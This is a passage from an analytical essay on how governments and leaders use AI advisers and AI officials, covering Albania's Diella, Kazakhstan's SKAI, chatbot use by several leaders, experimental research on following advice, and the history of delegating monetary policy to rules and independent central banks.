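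The majority's reading fits what Diella does now. The dissenters worried more about what the title could make acceptable. If the government later let Diella rank bids, officials might find it harder to overrule a "minister" than a piece of software, even though the court has found that they are the same thing.

### A board member in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has announced a larger formal role for AI than either of these countries, though in a company rather than the cabinet. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's shares in many of the country's largest companies, presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board.

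SKAI's vote gives it more than an advisory role, but a single vote decides the outcome only when the other members are evenly split. SKAI's influence therefore depends mostly on whether the human directors follow its analysis, as it would if SKAI had no vote. The vote also raises a question of liability. Directors normally have a reason to be careful because they can be dismissed or sued for approving a ruinous investment, but these threats don't deter a program.

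### Leaders who ask a chatbot

Leaders can consult a chatbot without issuing a decree, and usually nobody else finds out. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in a 2025 interview with the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI chatbots. Euronews reported that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether the government should think the exact opposite.

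The newspaper Aftonbladet responded with an editorial accusing Kristersson of joining a technology craze promoted by economic elites. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for government by ChatGPT. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned that sensitive data could leak. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that no security-sensitive information went into the tools.

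Swedes had not voted for Kristersson's human advisers either, and asking for the opposite view is one of the more sensible ways for a prime minister to use a chatbot. But a prime minister can ask a human adviser what they believe and why, and can dismiss one who gives bad advice. Dignum argued that an AI has no political opinion of its own and only rephrases views from its training data. She also worried that people who rely on a tool for simple matters may come to trust it too much on difficult ones.

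South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, publicly cited Google's AI model Gemini after critics objected that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine those bodies' independence. He replied on X that he had checked with Gemini. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry that followed. Before taking office, Lee had made headlines by saying that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis.

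Kristersson said he used AI to question his own thinking, whereas Lee used it to defend a decision. The issue was also a poor fit for a chatbot. Gemini can summarise the law on who may attend a cabinet meeting, but whether an invitation puts pressure on investigators is a political judgement. Any leader can also rephrase a question until the answer is favourable, then quote only that answer to the public. Nothing suggests that Lee did this, but readers of the post had no way to check.

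Tech.eu reports that Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and to ask which podcasts to appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used any chatbot for ministerial business since taking office that month, according to the government's reply to a freedom of information request made in April 2026.

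Both ministers still seem to use AI. Kendall told the BBC that she uses it personally rather than at work, and Narayan reportedly uses ChatGPT in a personal capacity for "core research" and background information. For a minister responsible for AI, personal research must be hard to separate from ministerial business. Ministers may also avoid using chatbots at work because a journalist could obtain the conversations through a freedom of information request.

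Meanwhile, their officials are expected to use AI. The government says one of its tools, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. A spokesperson said ministers concentrate on steering such work and making the final decisions, "as the public would expect". Ministers who don't use AI themselves may therefore still base decisions on AI-written summaries.

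### Do leaders adopt AI for power or image?

| Case | Degree of delegation | Political system | What the leader could gain | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE cabinet adviser | Analysis or recommendation; no advice published | Federation of monarchies | A view into federal boards, and prestige | None visible |
| UAE AI agents | Decisions, planned for half of government | Federation of monarchies | Lower costs and tighter control of officials | None visible |
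| Albania's Diella | Analysis of bids, still in development | Parliamentary democracy | A reputation for fighting corruption | Protest in parliament, a constitutional case and a lawsuit |
| Kazakhstan's SKAI | One vote on a company board | Presidential system with weak opposition | A reputation for modernity | Unclear |
| Kristersson's chatbots | Analysis | Parliamentary democracy | A quick second opinion | Criticism from researchers and the press |
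| Lee's use of Gemini | Analysis, quoted to defend a decision | Presidential democracy | A seemingly neutral ally | Public outcry |
| Kyle's use of ChatGPT | Analysis | Parliamentary democracy | Quick policy advice | Successors report no ministerial use |

The most ambitious plans come from countries where leaders face little organised opposition. The UAE's rulers could put AI on every federal board without winning a vote or defending the idea in court. Rama faced a disrupted parliament and a year of litigation despite his comfortable majority. However, seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the lack of visible backlash in the UAE is weak evidence of what people there think, because criticising the rulers is dangerous.

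The UAE is the best evidence for the idea that leaders adopt AI to increase their power. The new system reports on decisions made in bodies that the rulers oversee, the rulers assess ministers on how fast they adopt AI, and the president's brother supervises the whole programme. But the government also says it wants cheaper and faster services, and it has been digitising them for 20 years. A ruler who cared only about efficiency might have done much the same. It would help to know whether the system ever examines the rulers' own projects or only those of their subordinates.

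Albania offers better evidence that giving AI an official role can help a leader's image than that it can increase his power. Diella brought Rama worldwide attention and a prize in Dubai, but the court found that the decrees had given him no new power. The image then became a liability. The arrests at the agency that built Diella made international news because Rama had promised that Diella would end corruption, whereas ministries often buy software from troubled agencies without much notice.

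The chatbot cases fit the claim less well. Convenience seems enough to explain why Kristersson and Kyle used ChatGPT, and neither gained any obvious prestige from it. Kendall and Narayan may well avoid chatbots at work out of concern for their image. But if concern for image can explain both using AI and avoiding it, the claim predicts very little. A narrower version holds up better, in which leaders advertise AI where they expect their audience to admire it and stress human judgement where they expect voters to be suspicious. On that account, Kristersson and Lee misjudged their audience.

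The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because leaders announce the uses of AI that they think will impress people, and journalists expose the ones that will embarrass those leaders. A finance minister who quietly asked an AI system to check a budget, and changed the budget because of the answer, would appear in neither group. Uses that serve a leader's image are therefore bound to be overrepresented, while the forecasting and drafting tools in central banks and treasuries attract much less attention.

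A leader who followed an AI recommendation that cost allies money would be the clearest evidence against the claim, but no such case is publicly known. Albania may eventually provide one. Public contracts are among the most valuable favours a government can hand out, so the theory that politicians hold on to patronage predicts that Rama will not let an AI system decide who gets them. He has promised to do almost exactly that, but more than a year later, officials still award the contracts. It would be strong evidence against the theory if Diella began ranking bids, the government published the rankings, and companies close to the governing party started to lose.

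## What studies show about how officials and voters respond to advice

Leaders who have talked about using AI chose what to reveal. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers randomly assign who receives advice and record what everyone does. In the best experiments with real officials, the advice came from people, not AI, but the results give a baseline for how often officials act on good advice.

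### Brazilian mayors and a cheap reform

Brazilian mayors resemble national leaders in that voters elect them directly and they have wide personal control over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention. They randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes.

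About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about 4 points when averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend.

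Reminder letters are an unusually easy reform, since they are cheap and don't require anyone to give up a subsidy. Good advice could have a much smaller effect on a harder reform. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as mayors who could. This is at most weak evidence that elections matter less than theories of political incentives predict, because the letters carry little electoral risk.

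In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the results of a real study. On average they offered tickets worth about $36, and they offered more for large studies than for small ones, but they didn't care whether a study came from the United States or from a country closer to Brazil's income. After seeing the result, most moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

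Mayors wanted evidence and often acted on it, but the evidence itself may not have persuaded them to send the letters. The invitation came from an association of municipalities that they trusted, and the presenter described a specific policy they could copy. The researchers acknowledge that a recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well. If so, an AI system's recommendation could spread through local government because a trusted body passed it on, even if its analysis was poor.

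### Why cities drop policies that work

Thirty American cities had even better conditions for following evidence, but most of the time they did not follow it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that the cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve government letters and emails. In a typical trial, the city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines the usual letter and others a simpler one. City staff helped design the trials and dealt with legal and political objections beforehand. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 to 17 percent.

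The cities went on to use the new version after 27 percent of the trials.

| Comparison between trials | Adoption in the first group | Adoption in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message / message was new | 67% | 12% |
| City's contact person still employed there / had left | 33% | 19% |
| Larger city / smaller city | 32% | 22% |
| Clear positive effect / negative effect | 30% | 25% |
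| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% | 17% |

Whether the message had worked made surprisingly little difference. The gap between messages with the largest and smallest effects looks substantial, but it could be due to chance because there were so few trials. Whether the city already sent a message of that kind mattered most. It made a difference of 55 points, whereas researchers and nudge unit staff had predicted 11.

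DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this pattern to organisational inertia. An existing letter has someone responsible for it and a date when it goes out, so changing the wording is easy. A new letter has neither once the trial ends, and cities usually stopped sending it. Cost doesn't explain the pattern, which was similar for emails, and they cost almost nothing to send. Staff hadn't forgotten the results either, since 14 of the 15 who were asked years later recalled them correctly. City employees said it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

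The same pattern may have occurred in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data on mayors, and the information session seemed to have a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending some communication to taxpayers.

This suggests that better analysis may not produce better policy, and that governments may follow AI advice unevenly. For example, a government might be advised to end a fuel subsidy and send cash to poor families. It already has a way to change the pump price, but it may have no list of poor families and no way to pay them. Inertia could then lead it to raise the price without paying the compensation, which would leave the poor worse off than either the full plan or no reform. An AI system could help set up the payments, but someone in charge would still have to decide that they mattered.

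### How officials weigh good and bad news

Officials who read the evidence may also draw the wrong conclusion from it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly government staff who run programmes or advise on them. The others were researchers and aid agency staff. Presidents rarely read studies, so the people who brief them are useful to test.

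Participants considered an imaginary programme that pays families to keep their children in school, in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled. They assigned probabilities to its possible effects, saw the results of two made-up studies, and then revised their probabilities. The researchers randomly included a result two points better or two points worse than the participant expected, and varied how precise the studies appeared to be.

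If an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points, and a study as reliable as the official's existing knowledge finds a rise of 4, the new estimate should be 3. If the study is much less reliable, the estimate should hardly change. Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and they gave too little weight to how precise the findings were. According to Vivalt and Coville, the two errors together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 percent too large, and to be nearly certain that the outcome will fall within a range that is 31 percent too narrow.

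Policymakers were initially more optimistic than researchers and more confident in their estimates, despite knowing less about the programmes. But they were not noticeably worse at learning from new results, so their optimism may come from the evidence they had seen before. The preference for good news is also less certain than these figures suggest. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among Brazilian officials, although their test was less precise.

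An AI adviser could correct some of these errors by doing the arithmetic for the official, or make them worse by reporting the most encouraging studies to someone who hopes for good news. How it presents uncertainty also matters. Participants paid more attention to a study's reliability when they saw how many people it had covered than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. A minister may therefore be more cautious about a forecast when told that it rests on twelve yearly observations than when given a range of percentages.

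### When the advice comes from an algorithm

Officials could respond badly to an algorithm in two opposite ways. They could follow its advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or they could follow only the advice that fits what they already believe, which is called selective adherence.

In a series of Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

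The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. When the researchers later repeated the design with civil servants, they did not find this pattern. But a scandal had just broken over a Dutch government algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made the officials more cautious.

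*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, used a realistic mock-up of software that predicts where crime will occur. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations more when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase the officers' trust.

Preferring advice that matches one's own judgement can be reasonable. An officer who knows a neighbourhood well has some reason to doubt software that contradicts that knowledge. This doubt can stop a faulty recommendation from doing harm, but it stops a correct one just as easily. If ministers behave the same way, those who already want to end fuel subsidies will quote the AI's plan to end them, and those who want to keep the subsidies will ignore it. AI advice would then strengthen positions that politicians already hold, and change policy mostly where ministers had no firm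 view.

The lack of automation bias in the teacher experiments also offers only limited reassurance, because participants had the contradictory evidence in front of them. A minister whose economists have stopped preparing alternatives would not, and might follow a wrong recommendation without overlooking any warning. The experiments tested whether people ignore such evidence when they have it, but did not measure how often a government using AI would still produce it.

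### Pension savers and two AI advisers

The more detailed experiments on AI economic advice used members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about ministers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 employees in South Korea whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an unnamed AI system, and could then change the allocation. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their final allocation performed in a simulation.

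Participants saw one of two randomly assigned recommendations from OpenAI models that had received identical information about the products. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation put 50 percent of the money into two risky products with high past returns, while GPT-4o's put 10 percent into the same two and spread the rest widely.

After seeing the advice, 81 percent of participants changed their allocation. Of those, 95 percent moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. Across all participants, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in the final portfolios. A short written rationale made no detectable difference. People advised by other people also tend to move towards the advice while giving too much weight to their own first idea.

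The choice of AI model could therefore affect policy even if a government only partly follows the advice. Suppose one model recommends a top tax rate of 57 percent and another recommends 73 percent. If ministers responded as the pension savers did, switching models would change the final rate by about 6 points. The real change might well be smaller, because ministers have parties and voters to consider. But they would be less likely than a researcher to know what the other model would have recommended.

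Even a single model gave varying advice. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used the most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times for GPT-4o. These models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. A ministry could easily check by asking its question many times and seeing how much the answers vary.

The savers were poor judges of when to resist the AI's advice. After the task, 27 percent believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of about 3 percent. People with this belief changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change followed the AI's recommendation. Following the advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk.

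### People adopt more readily when they can overrule

How much control people keep also affects whether they accept an AI system. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 people in German laboratories play competing sellers. Two sellers each set a price from 0 to 5, and customers bought from the cheaper one. The sellers earned most if both charged 4, but each was tempted to undercut the other.

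A third of the participants set prices on their own. Another third could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. The rest could take the algorithm's recommendations and overrule them in any round. The algorithm had learned to charge 4 and to punish a rival who undercut it by briefly dropping its own price to 1. Participants knew that two sellers who both used it would earn the maximum.

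Over five games, between 45 and 86 percent of participants chose to use the algorithm. The share was on average 29 percentage points higher when participants could overrule the algorithm. The share fell as they gained experience, and it fell faster among those who had to give up control completely.

Prices were lower when sellers had access to an algorithm, which was less expected. In the final game the average market price was about 3.1 among sellers without an algorithm, 2.7 where sellers could hand over their pricing to it, and 2.2 where they could overrule it. Many people who had accepted the recommendations departed from them, often to undercut the other seller. That set off the algorithm's punishments, and sellers then struggled to get back to the high price, which hurt them but benefited their customers.

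Adoption is therefore a poor measure of influence. The arrangement with the most users was also the one that made the algorithm easiest to ignore. If a government announced that every ministry uses an AI adviser, we would still know little about how often ministries follow its recommendations when they have a political reason not to. Use also fell as people gained experience, which is another reason not to read much into early enthusiasm.

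### Assuming that the AI wants what you want

People may delegate to AI because they overestimate how closely its choices will match their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made choices about risk, waiting for money and sharing with others, and in simple strategic games. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose in the same situations on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy.

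In every situation, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants tended to expect the AI to share their preferences. Cautious people, for instance, expected more cautious choices from it than bold people did, although they were all predicting the same model. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately.

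He and colleagues use a simple model to show that this mistake can make a better AI harmful. Suppose a minister can either study a question personally, which takes 10 units of time and effort, or leave it to an AI whose aims differ from the minister's. The loss from the AI's choice grows with the square of that difference. A minister who notices only half of the difference will therefore estimate the loss at a quarter of its real size.

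When an AI's real loss is 48, the minister sees a loss of 12 and decides to study the question. Developers then improve the AI, which lowers its real loss to 36 and the loss the minister sees to 9. Delegation now looks worthwhile to the minister, though it isn't yet, so the minister delegates and ends up far worse off than before.

The numbers are invented, but the danger is plausible for a general chatbot, which has no stated economic objective for a minister to check. A minister who cares most about cheap petrol and one who cares most about the deficit might each assume that the same model shares their priority. A simple test would be to ask the model for its recommendations on a dozen past decisions before relying on it for a new one.

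Some evidence suggests that people want an adviser to share their values more than their conclusions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and gave them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. Participants most often chose the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against, picking it 40 percent of the time. They chose advisers that recommended the expected option less often, whether or not those advisers gave reasons they shared.

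This seems to conflict with the police officers' preference for advice that confirmed their judgement. One possible reason is that people are still curious when they choose whom to ask, but already have a view to defend when they decide whether to act on advice. The preference for disagreement weakened when Park and colleagues asked about using the advisers for new tasks. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew. They rejected all three advisers 12 percent of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38 percent of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf.

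### Why voters can trust a government more and feel less in control

Voters don't choose how much their government delegates, but they can punish it for the choice. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how about 1,200 people in Britain reacted to AI in tax administration, welfare claims and decisions about bail. Participants read short descriptions of each task. In some versions officials did the work, while in others AI helped with routine parts of it and made the service better.

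Reading about the benefits of AI moderately raised participants' trust in government, from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased their feeling that people were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Other versions described the same benefits but added one of three problems: the government would come to depend on the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Each addition raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level when officials did the work. With these versions, between 66 and 71 percent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

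Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and people approve, so it introduces more. As AI spreads, people learn about its problems and turn against it, but by then the government may have lost the staff who could take the work back.

The experiment doesn't show that this will happen. Participants read about the drawbacks of AI but not about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be hard to challenge or understand. A fairer comparison might have produced a smaller drop in trust. The tasks also involved handling individual cases, and voters may care less, or may never find out, when AI advises a minister on the budget.

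### How the question changes the answer

The British experiment also shows why polls about AI in government are hard to interpret. Participants said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. Forty-five percent wanted more after reading about human officials, compared with 23 percent after reading about AI that worked well. The lower figure does not necessarily show opposition to AI, because many participants may have judged "more" against the state they had just read about and felt that it already used enough.

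Some survey questions combine several proposals. In 2019, IE University in Spain reported that about a quarter of the Europeans it surveyed favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, 51 percent of the Europeans it surveyed favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. The surveys covered different sets of countries two years apart, so wording can't account for the whole difference. But the later question also proposed having fewer politicians, so someone who thought parliament was too large could say yes without having much faith in algorithms.

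Distrust of politicians can raise support for AI even if nobody's opinion of AI improves. Suppose a voter rates AI 4 out of 10 for making fair decisions and politicians 5, and so prefers politicians. If a corruption scandal lowers the politicians' score to 3, the voter will prefer AI.

Distrust of government probably doesn't fully explain support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. In IE University's 2021 survey, 75 percent of respondents in China supported the idea, though people in China usually report high trust in their government. A majority of Americans, who report much lower trust, opposed it. General enthusiasm for technology may matter as much as distrust, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey.

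Support that rests on distrust of politicians would be fragile. Voters who want AI because they think politicians are corrupt are imagining a system that politicians don't control, but ministers would choose the supplier, set the objective and decide which recommendations to publish. A pollster could test whether support depends on that assumption by asking half the respondents about "an AI system" and the other half about "an AI system chosen by the government".

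### The leaders nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested how a head of government responds to AI advice on a decision that could lead to their removal from office. The Brazilian mayors had real power, but their choice was easy and their advice came from people. The Korean savers received AI advice but risked only a small bonus. An experiment on prime ministers would be difficult because there are few of them, they are secretive, and they are unlikely to let researchers assign their briefings at random.

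Researchers could repeat the Brazilian experiment with one recommendation, presented to different mayors as the work of an AI system, university researchers, or the mayors' own association. Mayors might agree to take part. Visiting the municipalities a year or two later would show whether the source had mattered. Adding a reform such as ending a tax exemption for local businesses would show whether mayors follow AI advice when someone powerful stands to lose.

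Such a trial would still leave out much of what a national leader faces. A president who devalues the currency on bad advice may face riots within days, while a mayor who gets business taxes wrong may lose the next election. An experiment could not easily show whether fear of that kind makes leaders stick to an AI's recommendation or ignore it.

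## What happened when governments handed policy to rules, experts and lenders

Governments have handed over economic decisions before, so history can provide some of the evidence that experiments can't. Economists have offered central banks formulas for setting interest rates, legislatures have put unelected officials in charge of monetary policy, and countries short of cash have accepted their lenders' policies. These cases show how much discretion governments were willing to give up, and for how long.

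### A formula for interest rates

The best-known formula comes from Taylor's *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993). John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, proposed setting the Federal Reserve's interest rate like this:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's normal capacity, and it is negative when output is below capacity.

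Suppose the neutral real rate is 2 percent, inflation is 4 percent, the target is 2 percent and output is 1 percent below capacity. The formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5, or 6.5 percent. If inflation rises to 5 percent, the rate rises to 8 percent. The interest rate rises by more than inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and people spend less.

The two weights of one-half in the formula are choices. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* describes a "balanced-approach" rule that gives the output gap twice as much weight. In the same example, that rule produces 6 percent. The half-point difference comes entirely from how much the central bank cares about lost output, just as two top tax rates can differ only because of the value placed on a rich person's dollar.

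Taylor's formula closely matched what the Federal Reserve had done from 1987 to 1992, apart from a period after the 1987 stock market crash. He still advised against following it mechanically, because operating a rule takes judgement and "cannot be done by computer". His main example was the oil shock of 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46. The White House's economic advisers estimated that a 50 percent rise lasting a year could temporarily raise the overall price level by about 1 percent. Another point of inflation would by itself raise the formula's interest rate by 1.5 points, at a time when the economy was already growing slowly. But oil for delivery at the end of 1991 had gone up by only about $4, a sign that traders expected the shock to pass, and Taylor thought raising interest rates would have been a mistake.

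A computer could now do much of what Taylor had in mind, such as comparing oil futures, surveys and several measures of inflation. The ECB's inflation model already uses 60 indicators. But Taylor also warned that each refinement makes a rule harder to understand. The public can work out a four-term formula and notice when the central bank departs from it, but hardly anyone could do that with a large AI model.

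### The bill that would have made the Federal Reserve explain itself

In November 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve publish its own rule for setting interest rates. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act of 2015* (2015), would have given the chair 48 hours after each rate-setting meeting to send Congress a rule that generated the chosen rate. The bill also spelled out Taylor's formula with its original numbers, and the chair would have had to say how far the Fed's rule departed from it and justify the difference in detail. If the Fed's rule changed materially, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, would have checked whether it met the law's requirements. A failed check could have led to a hearing and an audit of monetary policy.

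The bill would have let the Federal Reserve set its plan aside because of "changing market conditions", as long as it gave its reasons and submitted an updated rule. On the scale of delegation, the formula would have remained a recommendation, since no interest rate would have changed without a vote, though the bill would have made it harder to reject.

Supporters of the bill argued in the *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation* (2016) that a clear rule reduces uncertainty by telling the public what to expect. Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, had urged the House not to pass it, writing to congressional leaders that economists did not agree on a best rule and that no simple rule dealt adequately with the limit on how far interest rates can fall below zero (Yellen, 2015). She cited a study in which Federal Reserve economists estimated what would have happened if the bank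 had followed Taylor's formula after the financial crisis. Unemployment would still have been above 6 percent in late 2015, when it was actually about 5 percent, and inflation would have been somewhat below zero.

That estimate is a good argument against following the formula strictly, but the bill did not require that. Taylor made this point in *The Fed's Letter to Congress and the FORM Debate* (Economics One, 2015), where he wrote that the Federal Reserve would choose its own strategy and could deviate from it if it explained why. He also denied that the bill required a mathematical formula. On this point the bill's text supports Yellen, because it called for coefficients, a function relating the inputs to each other, and an inflation forecast calculated "with mathematical precision".

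Yellen's more important objection was that politicians could have put pressure on individual interest rate votes by comparing each decision with a formula and having auditors report within days. Since the late 1970s, Congress had set the goals of monetary policy and left the Federal Reserve to decide how to reach them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues the opposite, that a rule would protect the bank from political interference. Both effects are plausible. A published formula helps a central banker resist a president who wants lower rates than it prescribes, but it strengthens the president's case when the central banker wants higher rates than the formula does.

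The bill had only Republican sponsors and died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB3189* (2015). The Federal Reserve still uses such formulas as a reference. Before each meeting, its staff report the interest rates that several of them prescribe, and policymakers "routinely consult" them, according to its July 2026 report to Congress, *Monetary Policy*. The rules in that report gave rates a little above the actual range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The Federal Reserve kept the range unchanged in July and raised it in September. The Cato Institute's *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading* complains that the bank never gave a specific reason for the gap in July, and proposes a law requiring one.

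Even with such a law, the choice of formula would leave a lot of room for discretion. The Fed Agenda's *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) calculated the interest rates given by four rules that same month, which ranged from 3.76 to 6.01 percent. An official could have cited one formula to support leaving the rate alone or another to support raising it by two points.

Central banks may still do better when they stay close to a rule. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) covers nine countries and finds that more rule-like policy went with a more stable economy, mainly because inflation was steadier. The study uses the timing of policy changes to argue that the policy caused the stability, but this is hard to establish because rules are also easier to follow when the economy is calm.

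### Why politicians gave up control of money

Politicians have entrusted far more to central bankers than to formulas. One reason is that a government may sincerely promise something it will later want to take back, a problem Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, a government announces that it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build there. But people know that once the houses are standing, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

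The same thing can happen with inflation, as a simplified version of a model by Robert Barro and David Gordon shows. Suppose that each point of inflation workers didn't expect is worth 4 units to the government, because it makes labour cheaper and so creates jobs. Inflation also does damage equal to half its square. If workers expect no inflation, the government gains by letting it rise to 4 percent, where the damage from one more point would cancel out the benefit. But workers foresee this and ask for wages that match 4 percent inflation, so there are no extra jobs and the country is left with 8 units of damage. A credible promise of zero inflation would have avoided that damage.

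Kenneth Rogoff's solution, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), was to appoint a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker counts the damage from inflation double, inflation stops at 2 percent, and the actual damage falls from 8 units to 2. An adviser's bias hurt the leader in the models of advice, but here the leader gains from picking someone biased, though only if the leader can't interfere later. But such a banker will do less to protect jobs in a recession, so Rogoff recommended one who still cares about employment.

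Politicians had a less high-minded motive as well, since an independent central bank takes much of the blame when mortgages become more expensive.

Governments kept more control over central banks than the word "independence" suggests. Under New Zealand's 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank governor agreed on a public inflation target, and the governor could be dismissed for missing it. In 1997 Britain's government let the Bank of England set interest rates, but the Treasury still chooses the inflation target and can take back control of rates in extreme circumstances. In the United States, Congress set the Federal Reserve's goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and the president nominates its governors, subject to Senate confirmation.

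The American goals are loosely defined. The Federal Reserve itself decided that stable prices means inflation of 2 percent, and it decides how many jobs are worth risking to get there. The experts therefore set part of the objective as well as the interest rate.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without noticeably worse growth or unemployment. The economist Adam Posen objected that powerful groups that strongly oppose inflation, especially banks, might be responsible for both the independence and the low inflation. If Posen is right, a country that passes a law making its central bank independent can't expect the same results without such groups' support.

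### How secure central bank independence looks in 2026

In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegations and says he tried to fire her because of her votes on interest rates. No president had removed a Federal Reserve official since Congress created the bank in 1913, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

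On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she fights the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor, and must first tell the governor the charges and allow a reply. The court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were reason enough. In another case that day, it ruled that the president must be able to fire high-level executive officers at will, and the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception. Congress could still remove the protection by changing the law.

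The White House responded by setting up a committee of three Trump officials to consider whether there is cause to fire Cook. In November she refused to attend its hearing, which her lawyer called a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

The Federal Reserve has kept acting against the president's wishes. Trump replaced its chair with Kevin Warsh in May 2026 and wanted lower interest rates, but its rate-setting committee raised them by a quarter of a point in September. In early December it was expected to raise them again. Stephen Miran, a White House adviser whom Trump had put on the board, dissented at all six meetings he attended, and another official joined him only once, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed*. After the November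 elections, the president is one seat short of a majority on the board and will need Democratic senators to approve any new governor.

Less visible pressure is harder to judge, because outsiders do not know whether Trump and Warsh discuss interest rates when they speak. The two have spoken several times since May, and the calls that Trump has revealed do not appear in Warsh's published calendars, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026).

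The central bank's independence has held so far, but it depended on one vote in the Supreme Court and one seat on the bank's board. Public anger about prices may have protected it as much as the law did. A president who forces interest rates down during high inflation risks being blamed when grocery bills next rise, and the cost of living had just contributed to the president's party losing control of Congress.

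### When lenders set the conditions

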